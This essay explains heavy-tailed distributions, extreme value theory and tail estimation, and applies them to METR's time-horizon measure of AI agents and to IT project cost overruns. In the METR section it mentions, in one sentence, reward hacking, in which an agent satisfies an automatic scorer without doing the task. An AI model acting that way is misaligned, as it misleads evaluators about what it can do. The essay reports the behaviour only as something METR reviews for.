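# Heavy-tailed task durations and the evaluation of long-horizon AI agents

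## Durations, heavy tails and time horizons

A quantity is heavy-tailed when rare, very large values account for much of its total. Hurricane damage is a standard example, because a few storms cause most of the losses. By contrast, no single person's height adds much to the combined height of a crowd. Heavy-tailed quantities are common. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart describe heavy-tailed distributions as at least as prominent as the bell-shaped normal distribution, and point to hundreds of applications in physics, biology, computer science and other fields.

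People who evaluate AI agents encounter or suspect heavy tails when they measure time. An agent here is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a browser, and a program that lets it act over many steps until it finishes a task or stops. The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit AI evaluation institute, introduced in 2025. It rates an agent by how long people take to do the same tasks. Software tasks take anywhere from seconds to months, and agents' running times and the damage from their mistakes also vary widely. If rare large values dominate any of these, an average over a modest sample can be badly misleading, and success on hour-long tasks may be weak evidence of success on month-long ones.

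### Three averages of five tasks

Suppose a programmer finishes five tasks in 1, 2, 2, 4 and 64 hours. The total is 73 hours, and the one long task takes 88% of it. The median, the middle value, is 2 hours. The mean is 14.6 hours, which is longer than four of the five tasks. The geometric mean is 4 hours, which is the fifth root of the product of the five durations (1,024). Averaging the logarithms of the durations and converting back gives the same result.

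If the long task had taken 128 hours, the median would have stayed at 2, the geometric mean would have risen slightly to 4.6, and the mean would have nearly doubled to 27.4. A manager who must pay for a hundred such tasks still needs the mean, because it is the only one of the three that gives the total bill when multiplied by the number of tasks. Whether a sample mean converges as the sample grows depends on the tail. The median describes a typical task. The geometric mean suits comparisons of ratios, where going from 2 hours to 4 counts the same as going from 32 to 64, and METR uses it to combine several people's times on one task. That choice has a modest effect on its figures. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that using the ordinary mean would raise the average human times by about 25%.

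### Hazard, survival and the task that is already late

The survival curve of a duration X gives the chance P(X > x) that a task has not ended by each time x. The hazard at x is the chance that the task ends in the next moment, given that it has not ended yet. Formally, it is the probability density at x divided by P(X > x). The task can end when a person completes it or when an agent makes its first fatal mistake. In the second case, the hazard is the agent's risk of failure at that moment.

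A distribution is heavy-tailed when its survival curve, P(X > x), falls more slowly than any exponential. In other words, e^(cx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive c. Some authors use the term only for distributions with infinite variance, but the broader definition is the usual one in probability theory. It includes the lognormal distribution, which has finite variance and is important for task durations.

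Four families of distributions cover most cases. The exponential distribution, with mean m, has a constant hazard. The Weibull distribution has a scale parameter s and a shape parameter k. Its hazard rises with time when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1, and its tail is heavy only when k is below 1. A duration is lognormal when its logarithm is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log spread. Its median is e^μ, and its mean is larger by a factor of e^(σ²/2). The Pareto distribution is a power law above some minimum x₀, and its tail exponent α sets how fast the chance of large values shrinks.

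The families differ most for tasks that are already late. The last two columns of the table give the expected remaining time for a task still unfinished after 40 hours and after 160 hours, under five distributions that all have a mean of 10 hours.

| Distribution | P(X > x) | Hazard | Further hours expected at 40 | Further hours expected at 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 2 | e^(−(x/s)^k) | (k/s)(x/s)^(k−1), rising | 1.5 | 0.4 |
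| Exponential | e^(−x/m) | 1/m, constant | 10 | 10 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ) | rises, then falls towards zero | 23 | 56 |
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | e^(−(x/s)^k) | (k/s)(x/s)^(k−1), falling | 38 | 67 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | (x₀/x)^α, for x ≥ x₀ | α/x, falling | 40 | 160 |

(Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.)

With a rising hazard, the expected remaining time falls as a task runs. Under the exponential, it is always 10 hours, however long the task has already taken. Under the three heavy-tailed distributions, the longer a task has run, the longer it will probably continue. For the Pareto, the expected remaining time after x hours is x/(α − 1), so with α = 2 it equals the time already spent. When α is 1 or less, it is infinite.

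Someone with records of fifty jobs probably couldn't tell whether durations follow the exponential or the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. The chance that the job takes more than 40 hours is similar under both, at 1.8% for the exponential and 1.6% for the Pareto. The chance that it takes more than 160 hours is about one in nine million under the exponential and one in a thousand under the Pareto.

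### Six quantities that need separate evidence

"Task length" can refer to several things, and a heavy tail in one is not evidence for a heavy tail in the others.

Human time, the time a skilled person needs for a task, varies across tasks. Fixing a typo takes seconds, while moving a company to a new database can take months. Human time also varies across attempts at the same task, because one engineer may find a bug at once and another may spend two days looking in the wrong file. Either kind of variation can exist without the other. Tasks could range from a minute to a year even if everyone needed nearly the same time for any given task. Or a hundred tasks could all have a median of one hour, each with a long tail of people who got stuck.

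Benchmark designers choose how long their tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, used 170 tasks that take humans between 1 second and 30 hours. The researchers wrote 66 of these, all 30 seconds or shorter, so that the suite could rate models from before 2023. The spread of human times in such a suite reflects what the designers needed and cannot show how durations are distributed in a software company.

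Overrun is the ratio of a project's actual cost or duration to the estimate, so it depends on the estimator as much as on the work. If planners predicted every duration correctly, each project would have an overrun of exactly 1, even if the durations were heavy-tailed. Projects that all take about a year will have widely varying overruns if the estimates were erratic.

The agent's own running time depends on how many actions it takes, how fast the hardware produces text and where the evaluator sets the limit. METR caps each run's time and its tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A run stopped by a cap gives a censored observation, meaning that its full duration is known only to exceed some value. The damage from a failure is a separate matter, since an agent can delete a customer database in a second, while a week-long run that achieves nothing may cost no more than its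 computing bill.

The success curve plots an agent's probability of success on a task against the time the task takes a human. It can look like a survival curve, but its horizontal axis orders different tasks by length instead of tracking the minutes of one run. A slow decline means that the agent still completes some fairly long tasks, but the curve would look the same whether long tasks were very common or almost unknown.

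### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times contracted professionals on its tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have about five years of experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each timed attempt is a baseline, and the geometric mean of the successful baselines becomes the task's human time. Baselines are expensive, so there are few of them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and put the typical number at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead.

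The later steps treat these human times as exact, but ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, and METR now runs each agent six times. An automatic scorer marks each run. If a task gives a graded score, METR converts it into success or failure using a threshold that represents human performance. Staff also review runs that look like reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task.

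Each agent now has a list of successes and failures, each with a human time t attached, and METR fits a curve to it by logistic regression. The regression makes the probability of success equal to 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = β(ln h − ln t). Since e^(−z) is then (t/h)^β, the success curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

At t = h the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon: the human time of tasks at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls away on either side. It is easiest to read through the odds, S/(1 − S), which equal (h/t)^β. With β = 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. (Some papers use logarithms to base 2, as Nguyen and Fithian do, and one must divide their slope coefficient by ln 2, about 0.69, to get this β.)

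For tasks much longer than h, the curve falls roughly as t to the power −β, the same form as a Pareto tail. Any logistic curve in the logarithm of t has a tail of this form, whatever data it is fitted to, so the form is not an empirical finding. Other curves with thinner tails exist.

Horizons at other levels of reliability come from the same formula. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon at level q, for any declining success curve, as the human time at which the curve passes through q. For the 80% horizon, set S(t) = 0.8. Then 1 + (t/h)^β = 1.25, so (t/h)^β = 1/4, and

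80% horizon = h · 4^(−1/β).

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a flatter curve widens the gap. METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, as reported on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Their ratio of about 5.5 gives β = ln 4 / ln 5.5, or roughly 0.8. With the same curve, GPT-5 has about a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task. Across the models in the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to β between about 0.8 and 1.

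Two numbers, h and β, determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR acknowledges that an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent improves on hard tasks, where it used to succeed a fifth of the time, because the extra successes flatten the fitted curve. The fit also depends on technical settings such as regularization, which keeps fitted parameters from taking extreme values. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in regularization lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

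### A horizon is not a running time

An agent's two-hour horizon refers to the time tasks took the people who did the baselines, not the time the agent spends working. On tasks that agents complete, METR finds that they are typically several times faster than humans, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would try, look things up and try again. METR does not publish exact running times, because they vary too much with the provider and the set-up, and does not use them in the fit, so an agent's horizon could double while its running time stayed the same.

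An agent can run for a long time without having a long time horizon. One that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row may run for days, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could have divided the problems and worked in parallel. METR intends its long tasks to be coherent pieces of work, such as debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes a new fault.

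A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length lies somewhere between always solving half the tasks while never solving the rest and having an even chance on each. METR reports that on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026 agents had become too capable for the suite, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than any in the original suite. The human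 completion times for those long tasks are estimates.

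## What the mathematics of extremes says about averages

Extreme value theory is the branch of probability that studies the largest observations in a sample. It limits how the durations of the rare, very long tasks behind a heavy-tailed average can be distributed. Its two central theorems hold for nearly every distribution in common use, so they are useful even when the distribution of task durations is unknown.

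### The longest of many tasks

Take n tasks whose durations are independent and follow the same distribution, and let Mₙ be the longest. Since Mₙ grows with n, the theorem concerns a rescaled version, (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ, where the constants aₙ and bₙ keep the result on a steady scale. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko in 1943, showed that if the rescaled maximum approaches any limiting distribution other than a single fixed value, then with suitable constants the limit has the form

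P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)).

This result is a counterpart of the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent quantities with finite variance is close to normal, whatever the distribution of each one. Here the type of limit depends on a single number, the shape ξ. If ξ is positive, durations have a power-law tail with exponent α = 1/ξ, and the limit is a Fréchet distribution. If ξ is zero, the limit is the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−x)). If ξ is negative, durations have a fixed upper bound.

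*Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* gives Gnedenko's constants for power-law tails as bₙ = 0 and aₙ equal to the duration that a task exceeds with probability 1/n. For a Pareto distribution with minimum x₀, aₙ = x₀ · n^(1/α). The probability that one task takes no longer than aₙ · x is then 1 − x^(−α)/n. The probability that all n tasks finish within that time is (1 − x^(−α)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−x^(−α)) as n grows. This is the Fréchet curve, up to a shift and a stretch of the horizontal axis.

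The constant aₙ also approximates the duration of the longest task. Suppose tasks take at least one hour and α is 1.5, so that the mean is 3 hours. The longest of 1,000 tasks then takes around 100 hours, and the longest of a million takes around 10,000. If durations were exponential with the same mean, aₙ would be 3 · ln n, and the longest tasks would take around 21 and 41 hours.

When a project's stages have heavy-tailed durations, an extremely long delay usually comes mostly from one stage, whereas with thin-tailed durations it would more likely be spread over many. This is because, for the usual heavy-tailed distributions, the chance that n independent durations add up to more than some very large x is approximately n · P(X > x), which is roughly the chance that one of them exceeds x by itself.

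A distribution with a shape parameter ξ of zero can still have a heavy tail. The lognormal and the Weibull with k below 1 are both heavy-tailed, but they have ξ = 0 because their tails eventually fall faster than any power of x. Extreme value theory separates power-law tails from all thinner ones, whereas a tail counts as heavy if it falls more slowly than an exponential.

### Time already spent and time remaining

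Planners rarely need the single longest task. They more often want to know how much longer a task will take once it has passed some threshold u. In the mid-1970s James Pickands, and separately Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, found that for high thresholds the excess follows an approximate law with the same shape ξ:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ).

The scale s depends on u, and when ξ is zero the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/s). Statisticians call this the generalized Pareto distribution. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, proposed the method for estimating the chance of extremely large future observations, and noted that the method's condition holds for all common continuous distributions. An analyst can therefore ignore the short tasks and fit two numbers, ξ and s, to the long ones. But the theorem describes a limit and does not specify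 how high the threshold must be, and the lognormal approaches that limit very slowly.

For a Pareto distribution the law is exact at every threshold above x₀. The chance that a task lasts at least y more hours, given that it has already lasted u, is (x₀/(u + y))^α divided by (x₀/u)^α. The minimum x₀ cancels, which leaves (u/(u + y))^α, a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/α and s = u/α. The formula given earlier for the expected remaining time is the area under this curve:

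∫₀^∞ (u/(u + y))^α dy = u/(α − 1), for α > 1.

With α = 1.5, a task that has taken 10 hours will on average take 20 more, and one that has taken 30 hours will take 60 more. Half of the tasks still unfinished at 10 hours end within another 5.9 hours, but about 3% take more than 100 hours in total. A manager who expects such a task to be done tomorrow will usually be right, but a budget for many such tasks based on that expectation will be too small.

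For an exponential distribution with mean m, the same division gives e^(−(u + y)/m)/e^(−u/m) = e^(−y/m). The result doesn't depend on u, the time already spent, so the expected remaining time never changes. For a Pareto distribution with α at or below 1, the expected remaining time is infinite, but the median remaining time is finite. At α = 1, that median equals the time already spent.

### How slowly averages settle

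The growth of the longest task also explains why averages converge slowly. When α lies between 1 and 2, the error in the sum of n durations is about as large as the longest duration, which grows as n^(1/α). The sample mean is the sum divided by n, so its error shrinks roughly as n^(−(α − 1)/α). With α = 1.5 this is n^(−1/3), so a tenfold gain in precision takes about 1,000 times as much data. When the variance is finite, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), and the same gain takes 100 times as much data.

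No estimator can improve on this rate in general. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys the best achievable errors when a distribution has a finite moment of order 1 + a, with a between 0 and 1. This means that the distance from the mean, raised to the power 1 + a, has a finite average. The error then shrinks as n^(−a/(1 + a)), and for every estimator there is some distribution on which it does no better. With a power-law tail, a can be arbitrarily close to α − 1, which gives the rate above.

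Their proof uses two distributions that differ only in a rare outcome. Suppose one task in 200 at a workplace takes 2,000 hours. Such tasks add 10 hours to the mean, but about 61% of samples of 100 tasks contain none. An analyst with one of those samples cannot distinguish this workplace from one where 2,000-hour tasks never occur.

The table shows how quickly the problem worsens as α falls towards 1, for durations that follow a Pareto distribution throughout.

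| Tail exponent α | Error of the sample mean shrinks roughly as | Data needed for ten times the precision | Share of total time in the longest 1% of tasks | Share of tasks shorter than the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times | 5% | 70% |
| 1.8 | n^(−0.44) | 180 times | 13% | 77% |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times | 22% | 81% |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 times | 46% | 88% |

The sample mean is usually too low, because most samples contain too few of the rare long tasks. The usual margin of error is a poor guide to how far off the mean may be. It relies on the sample's standard deviation, which depends even more on rare values than the mean does, and on a normal approximation that fails when the variance is infinite.

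When the tail index α is at or below 1, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average of a growing sample keeps drifting upwards. Real tasks always end, sometimes because someone cancels them, so in practice an average exists, but it may mostly reflect the cut-off. For a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 and a minimum of one hour, stopping any task that reaches 1,000 hours gives a mean of 62 hours, while raising the cut-off to 10,000 hours gives a mean of 199 hours.

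Even when task durations have a finite variance, estimating their average precisely can require a very large number of tasks. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb warns that the lognormal behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very heavy-tailed one when its variance is high. The lognormal variance formula implies that reducing the standard error of the mean to 10% of the mean takes about 170 tasks when the standard deviation of log duration, σ, is 1, about 5,400 when σ is 2, and about 810,000 when σ is 3.

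Some estimators handle extreme observations better than the ordinary mean. Lugosi and Mendelson describe the median-of-means, which splits the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so one extreme observation can distort only one group's average. If the variance is finite and the error may exceed its bound with a probability of at most one in a million, the guaranteed bound is about 21 standard deviations divided by √n, compared with about 1,000 for the ordinary mean without further assumptions. But the method can't supply long tasks that are missing from the sample, so when the variance is infinite, the error still shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

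Taleb recommends estimating α first and computing the mean from it, as αx₀/(α − 1) for a Pareto distribution. The formula extrapolates the unseen part of the tail, and Taleb argues that it works better than direct averaging. Near α = 1, however, a small error in α causes a large error in the mean. With 100 tasks and an estimated α of 1.5, moving α one standard error either way gives a mean between 2.5 and 3.9 times x₀. With an estimate of 1.2, the range is 4.1 to 13.5 times x₀. The result also depends on the assumption that the Pareto form continues beyond the longest task on record.

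### Estimating a tail from records

One simple check is the mean-excess plot. For each threshold u, the analyst plots the average time by which tasks longer than u exceed it. Exponential durations give a flat line, and Pareto durations with α above 1 give a rising line with slope 1/(α − 1). The right-hand end of the plot is unreliable because each point averages only a few tasks. A lognormal can also look like a Pareto over a limited range. Between thresholds of 40 and 160 hours, the lognormal tabulated earlier, with σ = 1 and a mean of 10 hours, has the same average slope as a Pareto tail with α of about 4.6.

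Another popular way to estimate the exponent is to plot the distribution on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line, and measure the slope. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, tested this on a million computer-generated numbers with a tail exponent of 1.5. (Newman's own exponent is larger by 1 because it describes the probability density.) A least-squares line through the logarithmic histogram gave 1.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. If the numbers were durations with a minimum of one hour, the fitted exponent would give a mean of 4.8 hours, while the true mean would be 3 hours.

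The Hill estimator avoids this bias. For the k observations xᵢ above a threshold u, it is

α̂ = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/u),

with a standard error of about α̂/√k. It works because the logarithms of Pareto durations, measured from the threshold, follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Averaging the logarithms is therefore an ordinary thin-tailed problem, even when the durations have no mean. On Newman's million numbers, the equivalent formula gave 1.500 with an error of 0.002.

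Small samples give imprecise estimates. Suppose five tasks exceeded 10 hours and took 12, 15, 20, 40 and 100 hours. The values of ln(xᵢ/10) add up to 4.97, so the estimated tail exponent is 5/4.97, or about 1.0, with a standard error of 0.45. The true exponent could be below 1, which would make the mean infinite, or close to 2, above which the variance is finite.

Censored observations also affect the estimate. If the team abandoned the 100-hour task, its full duration is unknown, so the correct formula counts only the four completed tasks in the numerator but keeps all five logarithms in the sum. The estimate falls to 0.8. An analyst who deleted the abandoned task would get 1.5 and conclude that the mean was finite. The correct formula still assumes that people do not abandon tasks because they expect them to take unusually long, an assumption that is often false.

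Raising the threshold excludes more of the tasks to which the power law does not apply, but leaves fewer observations. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, choose the threshold at which the fitted power law lies closest to the data above it. In their tests, this method worked well with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail. They suggest a minimum of about 50 observations for estimating the exponent when the threshold is already known.

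Their procedure then tests whether a power law is plausible. It generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits each one again, and counts how often the artificial data lie further from their own fit than the real data do from theirs. If that happens in 10% of cases or fewer, they reject the power law. They then compare the power law with rivals such as the lognormal, using the likelihood, which is the probability density that a fitted distribution assigns to the observed data. A higher likelihood means a better fit, but they favor one distribution over another only if the difference is too large to be a chance fluctuation.

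Clauset and colleagues tried the plausibility test on artificial samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential. With 100 observations or fewer, it typically could not reject the power law for any of the three. They also applied the whole procedure to 24 real data sets that people had believed to follow power laws, including city populations, deaths in wars and the sizes of blackouts. The power law was plausible for 17 of them. They could rule out the lognormal for only one, the sizes of web downloads, which the power law also fitted badly.

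Even when a lognormal and a power law both fit the data, the choice between them matters a great deal for extrapolation. A lognormal with a median of one hour and σ = 2 gives a 12.5% chance of exceeding 10 hours and a 1.1% chance of exceeding 100 hours, and a power-law tail with α = 1.07 can match both. Between those points the two barely differ: of 200 tasks, about nine would exceed 30 hours under the lognormal and about eight under the power law. But for a task still unfinished after 100 hours, the expected remaining time is 164 hours under the lognormal and about 1,450 hours under the power law.

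### What could make durations heavy-tailed

When the tests are inconclusive, Clauset and colleagues advise looking for a theoretical reason to prefer one distribution. Newman reports a conventional view that many mechanisms produce power laws and that different ones apply in different cases. Three mechanisms are especially plausible for projects: delays that multiply, a mixture of easy and hard work, and problems that cause further problems.

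Delays multiply when each one lengthens the project by a percentage instead of a fixed number of days. A vague specification might add 50% to the work, and slow review might add another 50% to the enlarged total. The logarithm of the duration is then a sum of many terms, so by the central limit theorem the duration is approximately lognormal. Suppose ten independent factors each multiply or divide a project's duration by 1.5, with even odds. The standard deviation of the log duration is √10 · ln 1.5, or about 1.28, and the mean duration is about 2.2 times the median.

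If the factors that affect a project's duration multiply together, taking twice the median time should be about as common as taking half of it, and projects exposed to more of these factors should have a larger spread in log duration. If delays simply add up, large projects should instead be relatively predictable. For example, a hundred independent steps, each with a mean and standard deviation of one day, take 100 days on average, with a standard deviation of only 10 days.

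Repeated multiplication can also produce a power law if it stops at random. Suppose each fix to a program exposes another fault with probability q, and each new fault doubles the total time. The chance of at least k doublings is then q^k, which gives a tail exponent of log₂(1/q). The exponent is about 1.5 when q = 0.35. It falls to 1 when q = 0.5, which makes the expected duration infinite.

In a mixture of fast and slow tasks, the expected remaining time can rise as a task runs, even if no individual task becomes harder. Suppose half of all tasks have exponential durations with a mean of 1 hour, the other half have exponential durations with a mean of 100 hours, and nobody can tell them apart at the start. The expected duration is 50.5 hours. After five hours, over 99% of the unfinished tasks are slow ones, so the expected remaining time has risen to 99 hours.

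Strictly speaking, a mixture of two exponentials is not heavy-tailed, because the hazard eventually settles at the slow tasks' constant rate. A heavy tail requires some tasks with completion rates arbitrarily close to zero. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape α and rate parameter b, the mixture has the survival curve

P(X > x) = (1 + x/b)^(−α),

which is exactly a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/α. If mixtures explain long projects, then sorting projects by type, technology or novelty should thin the tail within each group. Repeated attempts at one task should also look roughly exponential. The same reasoning applies to agents, whose chances of failure may differ between tasks that look alike.

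Cascades arise when the parts of a project depend on one another. A late component holds up two teams, one of them rushes and introduces a fault, and the fault delays a third team. If each delay causes R further delays on average, with R below 1, one initial delay leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) delays in total, including the first. That is 10 when R is 0.9 and 20 when R is 0.95. At R = 1, in standard models of this kind, the chance that the total exceeds n falls as n^(−1/2), which is a power law with no finite mean. When R is just below 1, the total follows this power law over a long range, up to an exponential cut-off. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with such a cut-off fitted clearly better than a pure one for almost a dozen of their data sets, including forest fires and earthquakes.

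If cascades cause the worst overruns, their triggers can be small, and a project's risk should depend on how tightly its parts are coupled as well as on its size. Dividing the work into parts that can proceed separately would then cut the expected delay sharply, since lowering R from 0.95 to 0.9 halves it. This would help much less if a project was late because the task was a harder kind than anyone realized. A fitted exponent cannot distinguish these explanations, because mixtures and cascades can both produce power laws. Dated records of individual delays and their causes would be better evidence.

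## Records of human projects

Few organizations keep dated records of individual delays. Most large collections of project records list each project's estimated and actual cost, so the best evidence of heavy tails in human projects concerns cost overruns.

### Cost overruns in IT projects

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, assembled records of 5,392 information technology projects that ended between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests. The rest came through 29 of the 367 companies the researchers had asked. Some of the 29 were consultancies or software suppliers, so these projects belonged to 872 firms. For 4,677 projects, the researchers could calculate the ratio of the actual cost to the cost in the final business case. The median ratio was 1.0, so a typical project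 met its budget, but the mean was 1.8. The largest was 280, for a small workflow project that had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

The researchers fitted a power law using the procedure of Clauset and colleagues. The law fitted best for projects that cost at least twice their budget, with a tail exponent α of 1.3, and it passed the plausibility test. (The paper prints 2.3, which is the exponent of the probability density.) With α = 1.3, the mean is finite, the variance is infinite, and these projects cost 8.7 times their budget on average. That average is very uncertain. When the researchers refitted the law to resampled data, the exponent averaged 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Varying the exponent by one standard deviation either way gives an average between 5.6 and 15 times the budget.

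The paper placed 26.5% of its observations above an overrun of 2, but this is a share of the IT projects that went over budget, not of all the projects. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) later gave the counts: 1,870 projects went over budget, and 495 of those more than doubled in cost. Those 495 are 10.6% of all 4,677 projects. Counting all projects leaves the exponent unchanged but lowers the chance of any extreme overrun by a factor of 2.5. Under the fitted law, 1.3% of projects cost more than ten times their budget, compared with 3.3% if the 26.5% had applied to all projects.

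Flyvbjerg and colleagues also conclude that the distribution of IT cost overruns has no finite mean. Their estimated exponent fell below 1 when they raised the threshold to any value between 7.1 and 18.8. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a survey, includes this result among its examples. The evidence for the conclusion is weak. Whether a mean exists depends on the far end of the tail, and for thresholds above 18.8 the estimate rises back above 1. The estimates also use few projects. The fitted law puts about 60 of the 495 above an overrun of 10, and with 60 observations an exponent near 1 has a standard error of about 0.13.

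The evidence against a lognormal is also incomplete, because neither of two tests compares it with the power law over the range to which the exponent of 1.3 applies. One test compared the two curves directly and decisively favored the power law, but it covered every project that had gone over budget, and nearly three quarters of those had overruns below 2. In the other, the researchers tested whether the lognormal was plausible for overruns above 10 and rejected it.

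Bad estimates can give cost overruns a heavy tail even when every project costs the same. Suppose each project costs $1 million and the estimates are uniformly distributed between zero and $2 million. The chance that the ratio of actual to estimated cost exceeds x is then 1/(2x), a power law with an exponent of 1 and no finite mean. Flyvbjerg and colleagues checked whether small projects, whose budgets may get less scrutiny, were causing the heavy tail. They split the sample into thirds by estimated cost and found similar tails in all three. Splitting by type of system, source of data or length of project made no significant difference either. These results also count against explaining the tail as a simple mixture of easy and hard projects, since sorting the projects should then have thinned the tails. But the hard projects may not be recognizable by size or type, and each group may contain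 some wildly unrealistic estimates.

The measured overrun depends on which estimate the analyst uses, because an early budget usually leaves more room for overspending than a late one. In a dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui over large capital projects, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues argued in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that a study must use one baseline and one price level throughout and include all valid and reliable data. The IT study uses a single baseline, the final business case, but it could include only firms that kept good records and agreed to share them.

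Some other kinds of project overspend more often than IT projects. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) uses data on 11,011 projects of 23 types and finds that 18% of IT projects cost more than 1.5 times their estimate, compared with 10% of road projects and 55% of nuclear power projects. IT stands out for the size of its largest overruns. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* also compares 23 project types and finds IT the riskiest. Percival's Substack summary of that article gives IT a tail exponent of 0.92 and an average overspend of 453% among projects that cost more than 1.5 times their estimate. That exponent is well below the 2022 figure of 1.3, although the two studies share authors and have IT samples of similar size.

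### Faults that spread between components

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the tail to cascades among interdependent components. They tested this by simulating a project with 300 components, each costing one unit. About half affected no other component, most of the rest affected between one and five, one affected 25, and one affected 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one randomly chosen component went over budget by up to 280 units. Every component that depended on it then went over by the same amount, and so on down the chain. The tail exponent fitted to the total costs was 1.5, close to the 1.3 of the real projects.

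The match between the simulated and real overruns is weaker than it appears. The simulated power law starts at an overrun of 28.7, which requires at least 30 components to overspend, whereas the real one starts at 2. Its plausibility test gave a p-value of 0.07, which the researchers accepted although it is below the minimum of 0.1 that Clauset and colleagues recommend. The result also depends heavily on the assumed links between components. Each component affects 1.5 others on average, above the critical value of 1, so a fault that starts to spread will often reach a large part of the project.

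*Activity networks determine project performance* (Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues, 2022) studied 77 projects with combined budgets of more than $10 billion. The frequency of delayed activities was consistent with percolation theory, the mathematics of how things spread through a network. Delays also spread outside the critical path, the chain of activities that determines a project's end date. These findings give some independent support to the idea that delays spread, but they don't show whether spreading causes the most extreme overruns.

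### Money runs over further than time

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011), an earlier study by the same Oxford researchers, examined 1,471 projects, 92% of them from public agencies. One project in six overspent by 200% on average, or three times its budget in total, but these projects took only about 70% longer than planned. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) gives more detail.

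| Projects | Average overspend | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,471 | 27% | 55% |
| Those over budget (47%) | 70% | 60% |
| Extreme overspenders (17%) | 197% | 68% |

The average overspend rises sevenfold from the first row to the last, while the average delay barely changes. Because the rows sort projects by overspend, they show only that the worst overspenders were not much later than other projects. Sorting the same projects by delay would give a higher average delay in the last row. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also counted 1,180 federal projects as finished once they had spent 90% of their budget, so some of these were probably still running and would end later than recorded.

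The group's sample of 1,355 public-sector IT projects has a similar pattern. The typical project had no cost overrun, but 18% of projects overspent by more than 25%. The average project took 24% longer than expected.

The 2022 data allow a more direct comparison because they include schedules for 962 projects and hours of effort for 158. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to each. The tail exponent was 2.3 for schedule overruns and 1.6 for effort overruns, compared with 1.3 for cost overruns. If the fitted laws hold, about 12% of projects that at least double in cost reach ten times their budget, but only 2.5% of those that take at least twice as long as planned reach ten times their planned duration. An exponent of 2.3 also implies a finite variance. The effort exponent is the least certain, because the plausibility test can seldom reject a power law with so few projects.

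Heavy tails are much better documented for project costs than for project durations. A schedule overrun is a ratio to the planned duration, so the distribution of overruns does not show how durations themselves vary.

### Records of hours and days

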